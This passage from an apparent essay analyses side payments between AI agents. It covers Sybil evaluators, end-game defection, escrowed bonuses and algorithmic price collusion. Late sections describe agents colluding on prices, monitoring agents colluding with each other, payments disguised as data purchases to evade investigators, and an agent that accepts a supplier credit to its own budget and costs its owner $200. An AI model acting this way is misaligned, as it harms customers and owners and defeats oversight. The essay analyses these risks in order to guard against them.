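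One operator can also pose as many evaluators. A proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would make each evaluator wait before starting and put up a stake that it can lose. The system would assign jobs at random, with each evaluator's chance proportional to its stake. An operator with 20% of the total stake would then judge about 20% of the jobs, whether it ran one evaluator or fifty. If three evaluators drawn independently decided each job by majority, the operator would control the result about 10% of the time.

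The opposite problem arises when an owner keeps an identity but changes the agent behind it. A mandate is tied to the agent's key, so a new model that uses the old key inherits the old model's authority and reputation, although it may behave differently. If the new model has its own key, its owner must sign a new mandate, but the firm still owes its existing debts.

The contract should therefore bind the owner, require notice of major updates and let the partner test the new version on a small exchange first. It should also allow for interruptions. Otherwise, a routine update that delays one delivery could count as a defection and cancel both firms' bonuses.

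### An end date that nobody controls

A data exchange often has no fixed last delivery, which helps sustain cooperation. In the repeated example, the agents can cooperate without a bonus if the chance of another round is always at least 3/7. But a firm that has decided to leave knows which delivery will be its last.

Suppose either firm can end the arrangement by giving notice, after which four rounds remain. Once notice is given, both agents know which round is last, so without a bonus they defect in all four and each gets 4 × 3 = 12. A firm that is about to give notice therefore has no future cooperation to lose. If it defects in the round before giving notice, it gets 10 + 12 = 22, instead of the 7 + 12 = 19 it would get by cooperating in that round.

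To prevent this, each firm can keep the last-round bonus of 3.5 in escrow and activate it only when one of them gives notice. Unless somebody has already defected, the agents then cooperate during the notice period and get 4 × 7 = 28 each. A firm that defected just before giving notice would get 22 instead of 35. The same 3.5 points can stay in escrow for as long as the arrangement lasts.

A program could also choose the last round at random. If it continued the game with probability 14/15 after each round, the agents would play fifteen rounds on average without knowing which would be the last. This works only if neither firm can leave early and the work can stop at any time.

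### Contracts that interfere with each other

A bonus that works on its own can fail when an agent has other contracts. Suppose firm C offers B $300 for exclusive access to the merged data. B's firm now gets $1,000 by withholding the data from A and $750 by sharing it for A's bonus. A would have to offer more than $500 to make sharing the better choice, but its firm gains only $400 from B's cooperation. A can't detect this problem from its own contract, which doesn't cover B's dealings with C. A could ask B to promise not to accept such offers, but it would need a way to discover them.

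An AP2 budget applies to a single mandate, so an owner that signs ten mandates of $1,000 has authorized $10,000. The owner also needs a limit on the total its agents can promise.

When one agent's work depends on another's, small failures accumulate. If each of ten deliveries in a chain succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. A bonus that depends on the final result would then go unpaid in about four out of ten cases, even if every agent cooperated. Paying each agent for its own delivery and excusing delays caused by missing inputs would be better.

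### When the payment harms somebody else

Suppose the two firms compete, and cooperating in the repeated example means keeping prices high. The bonus that got the agents to share data would also stop them from undercutting each other, and their customers would pay more. The bonus might even work better here, because anyone can check a published price, whereas the quality of merged data is hard to judge.

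*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate although they would benefit; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Side payments are a remedy for conflict, but if they work on any pair of agents, they will also help agents collude, including agents whose job is to monitor each other.

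Pricing agents can keep prices high without side payments. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple reinforcement-learning agents learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model agents also reached high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions could raise prices further. Both studies used simulated markets. Assad and colleagues found signs of the same effect at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

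Payments could make such arrangements more stable, because a fine, unlike a price war, doesn't hurt the firm that imposes it. They also let firms with different costs divide the profits in a way that satisfies both. But payments leave evidence. Competition law in the US and the EU generally requires proof that firms coordinated in some way, and a signed contract to pay for high prices is much stronger proof than two similar price lists. The firms could disguise the payment as a weekly purchase of worthless data, so investigators would have to compare the timing of payments with the firms' prices.

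A side payment can also lead an agent to act against its owner's interests. Suppose A chooses suppliers for its firm and has a budget for its own running costs. A supplier credits $50 to that budget, and A signs a contract with that supplier that costs the firm $200 more than the best alternative. This can happen if A's instructions or training make it try to protect its budget. AP2's limits wouldn't prevent it, because they cover only what an agent pays. The owner should send all incoming payments to an account that A can't draw on and exclude them when judging A's performance.

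### What cheap contracts could bring

Banning payments between agents would prevent these harms, but also many useful agreements. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi et al., 2025) argues that agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing contracts. In the data exchange, B's cooperation raises the firms' combined gain by $700 a week, from $400 to $1,100. If negotiating a one-week contract took $400 of staff time at each firm, the total cost of $800 would exceed that increase. If agents could negotiate it for $1 each, the firms would keep $698. The largest benefits may come from exchanges worth only a few dollars, which nobody would have tried to negotiate before.

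Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as congestion, and consider the overall effect an open empirical question. If sending an offer is free, B might receive 10,000 offers a day, and reviewing them at one cent each would cost $100. B could require a small deposit with each offer and refund it if the offer was serious.

Cheaper negotiation doesn't necessarily make checking the work cheaper. If an independent check of the data cost $300, the weekly exchange would still be worthwhile, but an exchange worth $7 wouldn't be. Cheap negotiation also makes it easier for agents to restore a bonus that a defection was supposed to cancel.

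Low bargaining costs might even help customers protect themselves from price-fixing by paying firms to compete. Suppose fixing prices earns two firms a combined $8,000 and costs 10,000 customers $1 each. If every customer's agent paid the firms 90 cents to keep competing, the firms would get $9,000 and each customer would save 10 cents. But each customer would do better to let the others pay, and firms that had never planned to fix prices could threaten to do so to collect the money. Competition law avoids both problems by prohibiting the price-fixing agreement, so customers don't have to pay firms to compete.
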